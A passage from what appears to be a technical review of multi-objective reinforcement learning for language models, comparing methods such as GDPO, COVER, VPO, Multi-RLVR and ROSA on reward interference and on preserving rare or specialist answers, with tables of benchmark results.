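Most of these results come from single runs, and the tests of AMRP's parts suggest that runs vary a lot. If a batch averages 0.1 above the running average, the progress signal changes a component's weight by less than 4% before the weights are rescaled. Yet removing this signal lowered AIME accuracy from 32.0% to 22.8%. Such a small change in weight probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

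It is also unclear whether the weights need to adapt. Yuan and colleagues tested a fixed weight of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others, under which a correct answer that fails the other two requirements earns only the same total reward as the shortcut. They did not report results for a fixed weight as high as AMRP's can become. Adapting the weights does not guarantee an improvement. One version of DRBO, an earlier method, raises the weights of low-scoring components, but it reached only 5.3% on AIME.

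### Interference across methods and models

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, examined how often some reward components improve at the expense of others. They compared nine ways of combining rewards, including fixed equal weights, Tchebycheff scalarization and methods that combine the components' separate gradients. Their six datasets covered mathematics, instruction following, programming, safety and summarization, and their models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

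For MATH-500 problems, the components were accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A response earned the clarity reward if it put an answer in a box and showed its steps. It earned the conciseness reward if it was shorter than the average length of all training rollouts so far. Lu and Jiang counted interference when a component fell from its peak by more than both 15% of its range and a noise threshold while another component improved. They chose 15% because it separated their accuracy-only runs from their multi-component runs.

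Lu and Jiang tested three small models with each of the nine methods and a new one they propose, and interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs. Eighteen of these involved the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the component that fell. When GRPO replaced the simpler policy-gradient method, interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs. Dynamic reward weighting, an earlier method by Lu, Jiang and others that adjusts the weights during training, reached a final accuracy of 0.361 on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, about the same as the 0.359 reached with fixed weights.

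The choice of model mattered more than the method. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most methods improved all three components. Qwen3-8B-Base also improved on all three, with accuracy rising from 0.31 to 0.80. However, Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost accuracy in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

To check whether reinforcement learning alone caused the decline, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each component separately. The figures are averages over three runs.

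| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.59 | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.48 | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.15 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when it was the only reward and by 0.141 when all three rewards were summed. More than half of the decline under the sum therefore came from training on the other components. The model still ended far more accurate than it began, but other models ended below their starting accuracy. Ministral-8B, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.51.

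The conciseness component partly explains why the losses were so severe. It rewards a response for being shorter than the policy's past average, however short that average already is. In the programming task, programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. In the summarization task, summaries shrank from 44 to about 4 tokens. Few developers would want summaries that short, so these results show the danger of a badly designed component as well as of adding components together.

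### Explaining the decline

Lu and Jiang explain interference through the covariance between a component and the summed reward. They consider an update that multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηs), where s is its summed reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities. The average of component m changes by approximately

η · Cov(r_m, s)

where the covariance is over the policy's responses to a prompt. The component rises if responses that score well on it also tend to have high sums, and falls if they tend to have low sums. Under a weighted sum, Cov(r_m, s) = Σ_j λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j), where λ_j is the weight of component j. A component can therefore fall if it is negatively correlated with components that carry a large total weight.

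Suppose 60% of responses take the shortcut [0,1,1], 25% are [1,0,0], 5% are [1,1,1] and 10% fail everything. Accuracy is 0.30 and the mean sum is 1.6. The covariance between accuracy and the sum is 0.40 − 0.30 × 1.6 = −0.08, so accuracy falls at first, even though the response with the highest sum is correct. If the same update continues, accuracy drops to about 26% and then rises as [1,1,1] replaces the other responses. In real training, that recovery depends on the rare [1,1,1] responses still appearing in training groups.

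The covariance predicted some of the changes in Lu and Jiang's experiments but missed the most prominent ones. In the instruction-following task, the word-count component, a stand-in for helpfulness, had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts, and it declined. But accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was almost never negative. In the safety task, the word-count component rose from 0.39 to 0.72 despite a slightly negative average covariance.

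Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the formula covering only a single small update. Shared parameters are another possible cause. Training that shortens responses to problems that need only a short answer may also shorten responses to problems that need long reasoning. The idealised update leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

Conflicting gradients don't explain the decline either. Researchers often test for conflict between two objectives by checking whether their gradients point in opposite directions, but Lu and Jiang found that the gradients were mostly aligned or unrelated. Methods designed to resolve such conflicts may therefore have had little to correct.

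To explain why some models avoid interference, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires the gradient to be large whenever the expected reward is far below its maximum:

½ ‖gradient‖² ≥ μ × (maximum reward − current reward)

If μ is small or negative, the inequality gives little or no assurance that training won't stall at a poor solution. In Lu and Jiang's analysis, μ is small when the policy assigns little probability to the best response, which suggests that models may get stuck more easily when the best answer is a rare mode. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, and some of the quantities in μ require too much computation for a modern language model, so Lu and Jiang could not check whether μ differs between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

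### Raising the weight of a lagging component

COVER (COVariance-floor Enforced Reweighting) keeps a running average of the covariance between each reward component and the size of the update that each response receives. If the average is below a target, COVER raises the component's weight by an amount that depends on the gap. It never lowers a weight directly, although a component's share of the total weight shrinks when other weights rise.

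On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER with its highest target for accuracy raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. It also reduced the drop in accuracy from its peak from 0.149 to 0.101, but the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or above, so with those targets COVER raised the weight of accuracy at every step. With the highest target, that weight grew from 33% to 74% of the total. A target of 0.15, within the covariance's usual range, did not help.

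COVER had mixed results elsewhere. It reduced the decline in the programming task from 0.141 to 0.090, though responses were again less concise. It did not prevent the collapse in summarization, where coverage of the reference summary ended at 0.053, against 0.054 under equal weights. On a seven-billion-parameter model, a low target raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but higher targets were unreliable. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one component at the expense of another.

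On the instruction-following task, Lu and Jiang tested whether the timing of the weight changes matters by comparing COVER with fixed weights equal to the averages COVER had used. COVER followed more instructions (0.714 versus 0.676) but scored lower on the word-count component (0.729 versus 0.764). Timing may therefore have some effect.

### GDPO in practice

GDPO, which normalises the reward components separately before adding them, reduced the loss of accuracy in its developers' experiments. Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows AIME results, averaged over 16 samples per problem.

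| Model | Accuracy: start | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: start | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, length reward for correct answers only | 55.4% | 53.3% | 57.7% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

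GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on AIME in every case, but with the ordinary length reward it was still less accurate than the starting model. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore holds for length in these tests but not for accuracy.

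With both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps, and its correctness dipped at the same time. The covariance formula cannot account for the dip under GRPO, because with two equally weighted pass-or-fail components, neither can have a negative covariance with the sum, whatever the mix of responses to a prompt. This supports the view that the dip comes from something outside the idealised update, such as parameters shared between easy and hard problems.

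Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy to 57.7%, the only result in the table that was higher than its starting model's. Under this rule, a short wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2. The rule protects correctness by giving no reward to the specialist in brevity, so it would not suit a developer who wanted to keep specialists of both kinds.

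Liu and colleagues also tested GDPO and GRPO on calls to external software, with one reward for the correct format and one for choosing the right tool and arguments. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its correct-format rate was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO reached a similar accuracy of 29.3%, but its format rate was zero. The different reward scales may explain this, since the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. In a group where rollouts differ only in format, the division enlarges the small difference in reward. Without it, such groups have little influence compared with groups that differ in correctness.

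The results of Yuan and colleagues independently support GDPO. With equal weights, GDPO reached an average mathematics accuracy of 52.5%, compared with 37.5% for GRPO. PPO reached 54.3% with the same summed reward, so GRPO's lower accuracy depended on the optimiser as well as the summed reward. Switching from equal weights to AMRP raised GDPO's average to 57.2%.

More independent evidence comes from *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026), which trained models without reference answers. One reward measured how many of a prompt's rollouts agreed on the final answer. The other, called self-certainty, measured how confident the model was in each token. Adding the rewards before normalising them lowered accuracy. A gradient diagnostic showed that self-certainty had roughly ten times the influence of agreement. The agreement reward ranges from 0 to 1, while the range of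 self-certainty depends on the size of the vocabulary, so part of the benefit of separate normalisation came from correcting a difference in scale.

### When extra components help

Adding a reward component can also prevent a collapse. Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on agreement alone, on self-certainty alone, and on both rewards normalised separately. With agreement alone, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. The model wrote long responses whose final answers agreed but were wrong. With self-certainty alone, accuracy also collapsed, and responses shrank from about 990 to 100 tokens.

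With both rewards, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% through step 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. For a while, each reward kept the model from exploiting the other's shortcut. Joarder and colleagues prevented the collapse by penalising the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the model's growing certainty. With this penalty, the model still had 89% of its peak GSM8K accuracy at step 340. They ran each training condition only once.

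This experiment shows that two imperfect rewards can be safer than one, but it does not show that they preserve rare answers. The agreement reward is higher for common answers than for rare ones. In a group of seven rollouts, an answer that appears once receives 1/7 and one that appears six times receives 6/7, regardless of which is correct.

Some behaviours that were rare at the start became common under a summed reward. In the tool-calling experiment, the starting model used the correct format in only 4.7% of responses, and GRPO raised this to 76.3%. At the starting rate, only about 18% of groups of four rollouts would contain a correctly formatted response. The behaviour probably spread because it had its own reward, which did not compete with the correctness reward. The contribution of the format reward is uncertain, however, because Liu and colleagues did not train a model on correctness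 alone.

One reward component can also help another by rewarding something the other requires. In Lu and Jiang's experiment, training on the clarity reward alone raised accuracy from 0.02 to a peak of 0.48, although that reward did not reward correct answers. The accuracy check counts only answers in a box, and the clarity reward requires a box, so the starting model's low score was probably due in part to presentation. But early in training, accuracy was slightly higher under the accuracy reward alone (0.51) than under all three rewards (0.47), so the clarity reward was not necessary in this case.

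Extra reward components can also bring improvements with little loss on the main task. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for programs that run without errors, the share of faulty programs on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, fell from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO. The average share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%, but on another programming benchmark it fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

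### Component averages and rare behaviours

A fall in average accuracy does not show whether the rarer strategies declined in proportion or disappeared. None of these four papers separates correct answers by strategy in its main results, so they provide no direct evidence about rare strategies.

These experiments provide better evidence about specialists. Yuan and colleagues counted the rollouts with the vector [0,1,1] and showed that this specialist spread at the expense of correct answers. But correct answers were not rare before training, when the model solved 86% of the MATH-500 problems and 26% of the AIME problems. A summed reward can therefore suppress a common behaviour if that behaviour scores poorly on enough other components.

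Accuracy fell proportionally more on benchmarks where the model had originally succeeded less often. With equal reward weights, the model lost 17% of its original accuracy on MATH-500, 39% on AMC and 74% on AIME. This would be expected if rare correct answers were more vulnerable, but AIME problems also need longer reasoning and training had shortened the responses, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

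Most of the losses involve length, either because the reward favours brevity or because a length limit makes long answers fail on format. The clearest exception is the ELI5 experiment, where citations improved and correctness fell. There is therefore strong evidence that training on summed rewards neglects correctness in favour of shorter responses, but much less evidence about other combinations of reward components.

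A policy trained on a single reward can also lose its correct answers. Joarder and colleagues found that the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model trained only on self-certainty had fallen to zero by step 120. It scored zero even when they sampled several answers per problem and counted the problem as solved if any was correct.

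## Language model experiments with sets of answers scored on a reward vector

A policy that earns one reward for a set of answers can earn more by keeping specialist answers that a summed reward would push out. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), developed by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, trains language models this way for systems that generate many candidates and select among them. With 30 samples per prompt, the best answer from a VPO policy was usually better than the best from a GRPO policy, but a single VPO answer was often worse. The evidence is mainly about specialist answers. Two related methods, Multi-RLVR and ROSA, can also reward rare modes.

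### How VPO scores a set

VPO calculates the reward for a rollout in five steps:

1. The policy writes several answers one after another in a single rollout (three in the experiments), so each answer can take account of the earlier ones.
2. The scoring procedure gives each answer its own reward vector.
3. The algorithm draws 100 random sets of weights from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes all combinations of non-negative weights that add up to 1 equally likely.
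4. Under each set of weights, it computes every answer's weighted sum and keeps the highest.
5. It averages these highest scores to get the reward for the rollout.

In symbols, the reward of a set S is estimated from the draws as

R(S) = E_w [ max over y in S of w · r(y) ]

where r(y) is the reward vector of answer y and w is a random set of weights. GRPO then compares eight rollouts for the same prompt, all scored with the same 100 draws.

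With two reward components, the first weight w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the second is 1 − w. The answer [1,0] scores w and the answer [0,1] scores 1 − w. The higher of these two scores is always between 0.5 and 1, and averages 0.75. The answer [0.8,0.8] scores 0.8 under any weights. If [1,0] is added to a set containing only [0.8,0.8], it scores higher than 0.8 whenever w is above 0.8. This happens 20% of the time, and the average gain in those cases is 0.1, so the set scores 0.82.

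The table compares four sets. The last column treats them as a group of four rollouts and gives their GRPO advantages.

| Set of answers | Average equal-weight score | VPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,0] and [0,1] | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.09 |
| [0.6,0.6] twice | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.65 |
| [0.8,0.8] twice | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.67 |
| [0.8,0.8] and [1,0] | 0.65 | 0.82 | +0.90 |

VPO rewards the two specialists more than two copies of a weak generalist, but not more than two copies of a strong one. A specialist adds to the reward only to the extent that it scores higher than the rest of its set under some weights.

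### What the best sets contain

Proposition 1 of the VPO paper describes the sets with the highest reward. Suppose a prompt has n supported answers and a rollout can hold m answers. If m is at least n, every optimal set contains all the supported answers, so it includes a best answer for any weights. If m is smaller than n, an optimal set consists of m distinct answers, at least one optimal set contains only supported answers, and increasing m always raises the highest achievable reward.

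The proof uses the fact that each supported answer is the only top-scoring answer under some range of weights. The Dirichlet distribution gives every such range a positive probability, so adding a missing supported answer always raises the average.

The proposition does not guarantee that unsupported answers are preserved. Adding [0.4,0.4] to the set of [1,0] and [0,1] leaves the reward at 0.75. The moderate answer raises the reward only while a specialist is missing. The set of [1,0] and [0.4,0.4] scores 0.58, compared with 0.50 for two copies of [1,0], but this advantage disappears once the policy produces [0,1].

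Like lexicase selection, VPO also gives no protection to a rare mode whose reward vector matches that of a common one.

If an answer gets full marks on every component, it is the only supported answer, and any set that contains it is optimal. In three of the four main tasks, correct responses get full marks, so extra answers help only while the policy cannot reliably identify the correct response. The proposition therefore does not by itself explain any variety that VPO preserves on those tasks.

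A specialist can also disappear because several sets are equally good. If a set holds two answers, pairing [0.8,0.8] with either [1,0] or [0,1] scores 0.82. A policy that always writes the set with [1,0] is therefore optimal, although it never produces [0,1]. The softmax gradient can widen an initial gap in probability between two equally good sets, just as it does between two equally good answers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that their result describes the optimum and not what happens during training.

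### Four tasks and five baselines

The experiments used Qwen3 models of different sizes on four tasks.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Reward components | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4 billion | reaching the exit, gold collected, diamonds collected, lava avoided | 100 mazes |
| MuSiQue | 1.7 billion | four supporting passages cited, overlap with the correct answer | 300 questions |
| EUREQA | 8 billion | five hidden people, places or things identified | 682 questions |
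| ToolRL | 1.7 billion | format, tool name, argument names, argument values | 80 prompts |

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues designed Maze to force a trade-off. The gold and the diamonds lie near opposite corners, and the step limit allows a route to visit only one of those corners. A route that never reaches the exit scores zero on every component.

Two of the five baselines, GRPO and MaxRL, used fixed reward weights and one answer per rollout. A third used GRPO with random reward weights for each training prompt. Max@k training also used fixed reward weights and one answer per rollout, but it rewarded each rollout for its contribution to the expected best score among k = 4 rollouts.

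The fifth baseline was Multi-RLVR, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced. In this method, the policy writes several answers in one rollout. In the VPO experiments, its reward was the sum of the three answers' scores under fixed weights, after duplicates were removed.

The table shows best@30 under the fixed weights. GRPO trained on these weights, so the comparison does not favour VPO.

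| Training | Maze | MuSiQue | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one answer per response) | 0.714 | 0.423 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| GRPO, random weights | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Max@k | 0.577 | 0.802 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| MaxRL | 0.464 | 0.776 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.436 | 0.633 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.593 | 0.832 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

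VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks. On MuSiQue, the average distance between reward vectors was 0.587 for VPO and 0.054 for GRPO. Both the answers and the citations improved. The best answer among 30 samples had an average overlap with the correct answer of 0.678 after VPO and 0.447 after GRPO.

VPO's lead over max@k training was much smaller, and on ToolRL max@k was slightly ahead. Max@k closed about 90% of the gap between GRPO and VPO on Maze and about 70% on MuSiQue, without using the separate reward components. EUREQA was the only task where it barely improved on GRPO. Each result comes from one training run per method, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

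Max@k scored higher than VPO on Maze, MuSiQue and ToolRL when three answers were drawn at random. But random draws usually mix answers from different rollouts, while VPO trains the model to produce answers that complement each other within a rollout. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues kept each rollout's answers together, VPO scored higher than max@k on Maze with two or more answers. On ToolRL, VPO scored within 0.011 of max@k with three or more answers.

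The untrained model had the highest best@30 on Maze, at 0.714 compared with 0.593 for VPO. VPO led it by 0.512 to 0.341 with three samples, and the two were about level with ten. VPO therefore made good routes easier to find in a few attempts, but it made some of the untrained model's routes too rare to appear in 30 samples. GRPO lost more of them. It scored 0.432 with either three or 30 samples because its routes for a given maze nearly always earned the same rewards.

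### Diversity without specialists

A large distance between reward vectors does not always mean that specialists survived. On Maze, the reward vector of a route that fails to reach the exit is 2 away from that of a route that reaches it, avoids the lava and collects nothing. The average distance of 1.006 under VPO could therefore come partly from failures. On ToolRL, the distance rose to 1.297, compared with 0.044 for GRPO. But the reward components had an average correlation of 0.86, so much of the spread was between answers that were good on most components and answers that were bad on most.

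Multi-RLVR shows the same problem on MuSiQue. Its answers were further apart than VPO's (0.814 versus 0.587), but its best@30 was 0.199 lower.

For MuSiQue, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also counted how many different reward vectors were in each pool of 30 and how many of these scored at least half the maximum.

| Per pool of 30 | Untrained | GRPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reward vectors | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
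| Different vectors with at least half the maximum score | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |

This is better evidence that VPO kept useful variety. The untrained model produced more distinct reward vectors, but few were good. GRPO removed most of this variety, while VPO preserved much of it and improved the quality of the answers. The counts still don't show how many of these answers were specialists, since an answer with two correct citations and one with three would count as different even if the second were better in every respect.

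VPO did not outperform GRPO when the reward components nearly always agreed. On UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts, a reward model scored answers for overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. After VPO training, these scores had an average correlation of 0.95, so few answers scored high on one and low on another. VPO's average score for a single answer was 0.700, no better than the untrained model's and below GRPO's 0.741. With 50 samples, VPO reached 0.776 and GRPO 0.779.

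However, the correlation does not reliably predict the size of the gain. VPO beat GRPO by 0.027 on ToolRL, where the correlation was also high. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured the correlations after training, so a developer could not have used them to decide in advance whether VPO was worth using.

### Which parts of VPO matter

Neither random weights nor multiple answers alone explain VPO's results. GRPO with random weights had the same best@30 as ordinary GRPO on Maze and MuSiQue, which fits the earlier result that random weights alone still amount to a fixed weighted sum. Multi-RLVR did worse than GRPO on MuSiQue and ToolRL, although on EUREQA it achieved about 70% of VPO's gain over GRPO.

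VPO differs from Multi-RLVR in using random weights and in taking the highest score instead of adding the scores together. Taking the maximum lets the policy risk low scores on two answers if the third is safe, while a sum rewards every answer for scoring well on its own. The experiments do not include a policy trained on the highest of three scores under fixed weights, which would have shown how much the random weights contribute. The strong results of max@k suggest that a good part of the gain comes from taking the maximum.

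VPO needs more than one draw of weights per prompt but far fewer than 100. On MuSiQue, best@30 was 0.688 with one draw, 0.864 with four and 0.860 with 100. Each answer needs scoring only once, so the extra draws took about 0.01% of the training time.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran further experiments on MuSiQue to test whether VPO benefited from better normalisation or from scoring more answers. GDPO's best@3 was 0.737, close to GRPO's 0.741 and below VPO's 0.779. With three times as many rollouts per prompt as VPO and the same number of scored answers, GRPO reached 0.763 and GDPO 0.765.

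Tripling the rollouts removed more than half of the gap, leaving a difference of about 0.015. This is smaller than the variation between VPO runs, which scored 0.742, 0.764 and 0.779 in three experiments on this task. VPO's advantage with 30 samples is better supported. In a second pair of runs, best@30 was 0.847 for VPO and 0.767 for GRPO, a gap of 0.080 compared with 0.104 in the main experiment.

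Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, also did not close the gap. On MuSiQue, both methods improved by about 0.02 as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.5. On EUREQA, the gap narrowed from 0.034 to 0.014, so some of GRPO's lost variety there was recoverable without retraining.

Another way to obtain specialists is to tell the policy which weights to optimise for. In the Maze experiment, each training prompt included the weights and an instruction to maximise the weighted score. The resulting policy scored 0.205 with either three or six samples, whether the test prompts contained the usual equal weights or random ones. It had collapsed to very similar routes and ignored the weights. VPO scored 0.512 with three samples and 0.576 with six.

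This failure is weak evidence about weight-conditioned policies in general. The policy scored 0.205, below the 0.341 that the untrained model reached with three samples, so it had failed to learn the task as well as to follow the weights. Each of the 1,000 training mazes appeared with only one set of weights, so training included no direct comparison between different requests for the same maze.

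### Rewarding several correct answers

In its original form, Multi-RLVR protects rare modes more directly than VPO. Multi-RLVR's reward is the number of correct answers in the set, and a separate format reward discourages repeats. A rare correct answer therefore adds as much to the reward as a common one, although only a limited number of answers fit in a rollout.

Puri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give three answers per rollout. The tasks were DDXPlus, in which the model gives plausible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms; a version of the HotPotQA trivia questions with some of the necessary passages removed; and MBPP, which consists of short programming problems. For comparison, they drew three separate samples from a model trained to give one correct answer.

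| Task | Correct-answer score, single-answer training | Correct-answer score, Multi-RLVR | First-answer accuracy, single-answer training | First-answer accuracy, Multi-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.62 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
| HotPotQA, passages removed | 0.17 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| MBPP | 0.98 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

For single-answer training, "first answer" means one of the three samples, chosen at random. The paper defines the correct-answer score as a fraction, but some MBPP scores exceed 1, so scores can be safely compared only within a row.

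Multi-RLVR produced more correct answers on every task. Across 30 diagnoses for each DDXPlus patient, it gave about eight different ones, compared with four for single-answer training. It also used fewer tokens, because its three answers shared the same reasoning. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses at once raised its score only from 0.62 to 0.67, so most of the improvement required training.

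The accuracy of the first answer fell on DDXPlus but rose sharply on MBPP. However, the single-answer model scored 29% on MBPP, below the 34% that the untrained model scored when asked for several programs, so it was a weak baseline.

The programming results also overstate the number of strategies. Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their syntax trees differed, and by this measure Multi-RLVR produced an average of 2.98 different programs out of three. In their example, three programs check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in whether they store the lengths or the text as an intermediate result. The third uses a different method, counting digits by repeated division.

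### ROSA and uncertain rewards

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, treat variety as a sensible response to uncertainty about the reward. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), assigns a probability to each of several possible reward functions. The policy samples n independent answers to a prompt. In its main version, ROSA takes the highest score among the answers under each reward function and averages these scores, weighted by the functions' probabilities. VPO's objective is a special case in which each random set of weights defines one reward function.

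ROSA can protect a rare mode if the developer can write a reward function for it. In the list-maximum task, one function could reward only working programs that filter, and another only working programs that keep a running maximum. Suppose both functions are equally likely, every program works, and the policy filters with probability p. The expected reward for a set of two programs is

½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½[1 − p²]

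This is 0.59 if the policy filters 90% of the time and 0.75 if it uses each strategy half the time. Adding the two reward functions would give every working program a reward of 1, so training would not favour an even split.

GX-Chen and colleagues consider reward functions that each reward exactly one answer, with no two rewarding the same one. They prove that if the functions are equally likely, an even split is the only optimum for any number of functions and any n of at least 2. If the probabilities are unequal, the optimum for a small set can still drop a mode. For three functions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the paper's formula gives optimal shares of 67%, 33% and 0% for sets of two, and 41%, 35% and 24% for sets of eight.

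ROSA also calculates credit for each answer separately, as the set's score minus the score without that answer. Suppose a set contains seven [1,0] answers and one [0,1], and ROSA uses VPO's random weights. The [0,1] answer gets a credit of 0.25, because removing it would lower the set's score from 0.75 to 0.5. Each [1,0] answer gets zero, because six copies would remain. VPO gives all the answers in a rollout the same advantage, so it can reinforce a useless answer that appears alongside two good ones.

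This credit rule reverses the usual drift towards common modes, but the correction slows as a mode becomes rarer. With two modes equally likely to be rewarded, sets of eight answers and no wrong answers, the softmax gradient shrinks the log-ratio between the modes by about 0.074 per unit of training time when the rare mode has a 1% share, and by about 0.008 when it has a 0.1% share.

The clearest language model test used the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems. Each of four reward functions rewarded correct answers in a different length range, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary policy-gradient training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced correct answers in all four ranges and solved about as many problems overall.

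The variety was partly superficial. For the problem (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, one ROSA answer had 196 characters and another had 4,245. The long answer repeated the same solution several times and added general remarks about complex numbers. The reward functions favoured different lengths rather than different methods, so they did not protect different methods whose answers had the same length.

In another experiment, eight judges each rewarded a particular final answer, but only six, three or one of them rewarded the correct answer. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training on the average reward and two cautious rules, which used the lowest judge's score and the average minus the judges' standard deviation. It also had higher pass@k on unseen AIME 2025 problems. Keeping several candidate answers is a reasonable strategy here because the policy cannot identify which judges are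 right.

One test, designed to favour ROSA, used a small model trained from scratch. One reward function gave higher scores to odd numbers and the other to even numbers, and the two scores always added up to zero. The model could learn nothing from the sum, but with ROSA it learned to produce both odd and even answers.

Neither research group tested ROSA and VPO on the same task. ROSA samples answers independently, so it needs no special prompt format and can assign credit to each answer separately. VPO generates answers in sequence, which lets the policy condition on its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. VPO can also use reward components that a task already provides, whereas protecting modes with ROSA requires a way to recognise each one. GX-Chen and colleagues say the value of generating answers in sequence is disputed for current language models.

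### Picking the specialist out of the pool

In most of these experiments, a behaviour counts as surviving if a good answer appears in a pool of samples. A user benefits only if a later step selects that answer. Best@k measures performance under perfect selection, and on MuSiQue it uses the correct answers to choose the best sample.

Whether VPO outperforms GRPO depends on how well the system selects among its samples. In the second pair of MuSiQue runs, a single sample scored 0.735 on average under GRPO and 0.663 under VPO, while the best of 30 scored 0.767 under GRPO and 0.847 under VPO. If a selector finds the best answer with probability q and otherwise picks at random, VPO scores higher only when q is above about 0.47. GRPO would have been the better choice for a system that shows users the first answer it generates.

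Programming is a more natural setting for VPO because a system can run tests on each candidate. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO and with VPO, using each test case as a reward component. On 279 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, GRPO solved more with one sample per problem, but VPO overtook it as the number of samples grew.

They then used both models in OpenEvolve, a search program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve earlier programs. They chose 50 problems that neither model had solved with 30 samples and reported results for the 32 on which both searches finished 200 rounds, or about 600 candidates per problem. The search with the VPO model kept solving new problems, including some that neither model had solved by plain sampling, while the search with the GRPO model soon stopped improving.

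This supports the argument that low-scoring specialists can help a later search, but does not establish that specialists were the reason. In separate samples for the same 32 problems, the best of 30 programs passed 44% of the tests on average under VPO and 26% under GRPO, so the VPO search may have succeeded only because it started from better programs. The paper does not trace the successful programs back to their ancestors, as Helmuth and colleagues did in their study of lexicase selection. The search also received feedback from the same tests that decided whether it had succeeded, which would not be possible if a user had only a few example tests.

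When no test is available, the policy's confidence might help select among answers. Puri and colleagues trained a version of Multi-RLVR that states a probability for each answer and loses reward when its probabilities are inaccurate. On DDXPlus, the stated confidence in the first answer differed from its actual accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 16 points without this penalty. On the trivia questions with missing passages, the difference was still 31 points. The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 1, even though all three answers were usually wrong.

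## Language model experiments that pay more for rare correct answers

A training method can protect rare correct answers without separate reward components by keeping one measure of correctness and giving more weight to rarer correct rollouts. On tasks with several right answers, such methods have preserved more of those answers than GRPO, usually with little or no reported loss of accuracy. The evidence concerns rare modes, and most of the methods need a reliable way to tell which answers are alike.

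### One group under four rules

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the list-maximum task. Four filter out the text, one keeps a running maximum, and three crash for different reasons. The table gives each program's advantage under GRPO and under three rules that account for rarity.

| Rule | Each filtering program | Running maximum | Each crashing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.72 | +0.72 | −1.21 |
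| Uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning | +0.18 | +0.72 | −1.21 |
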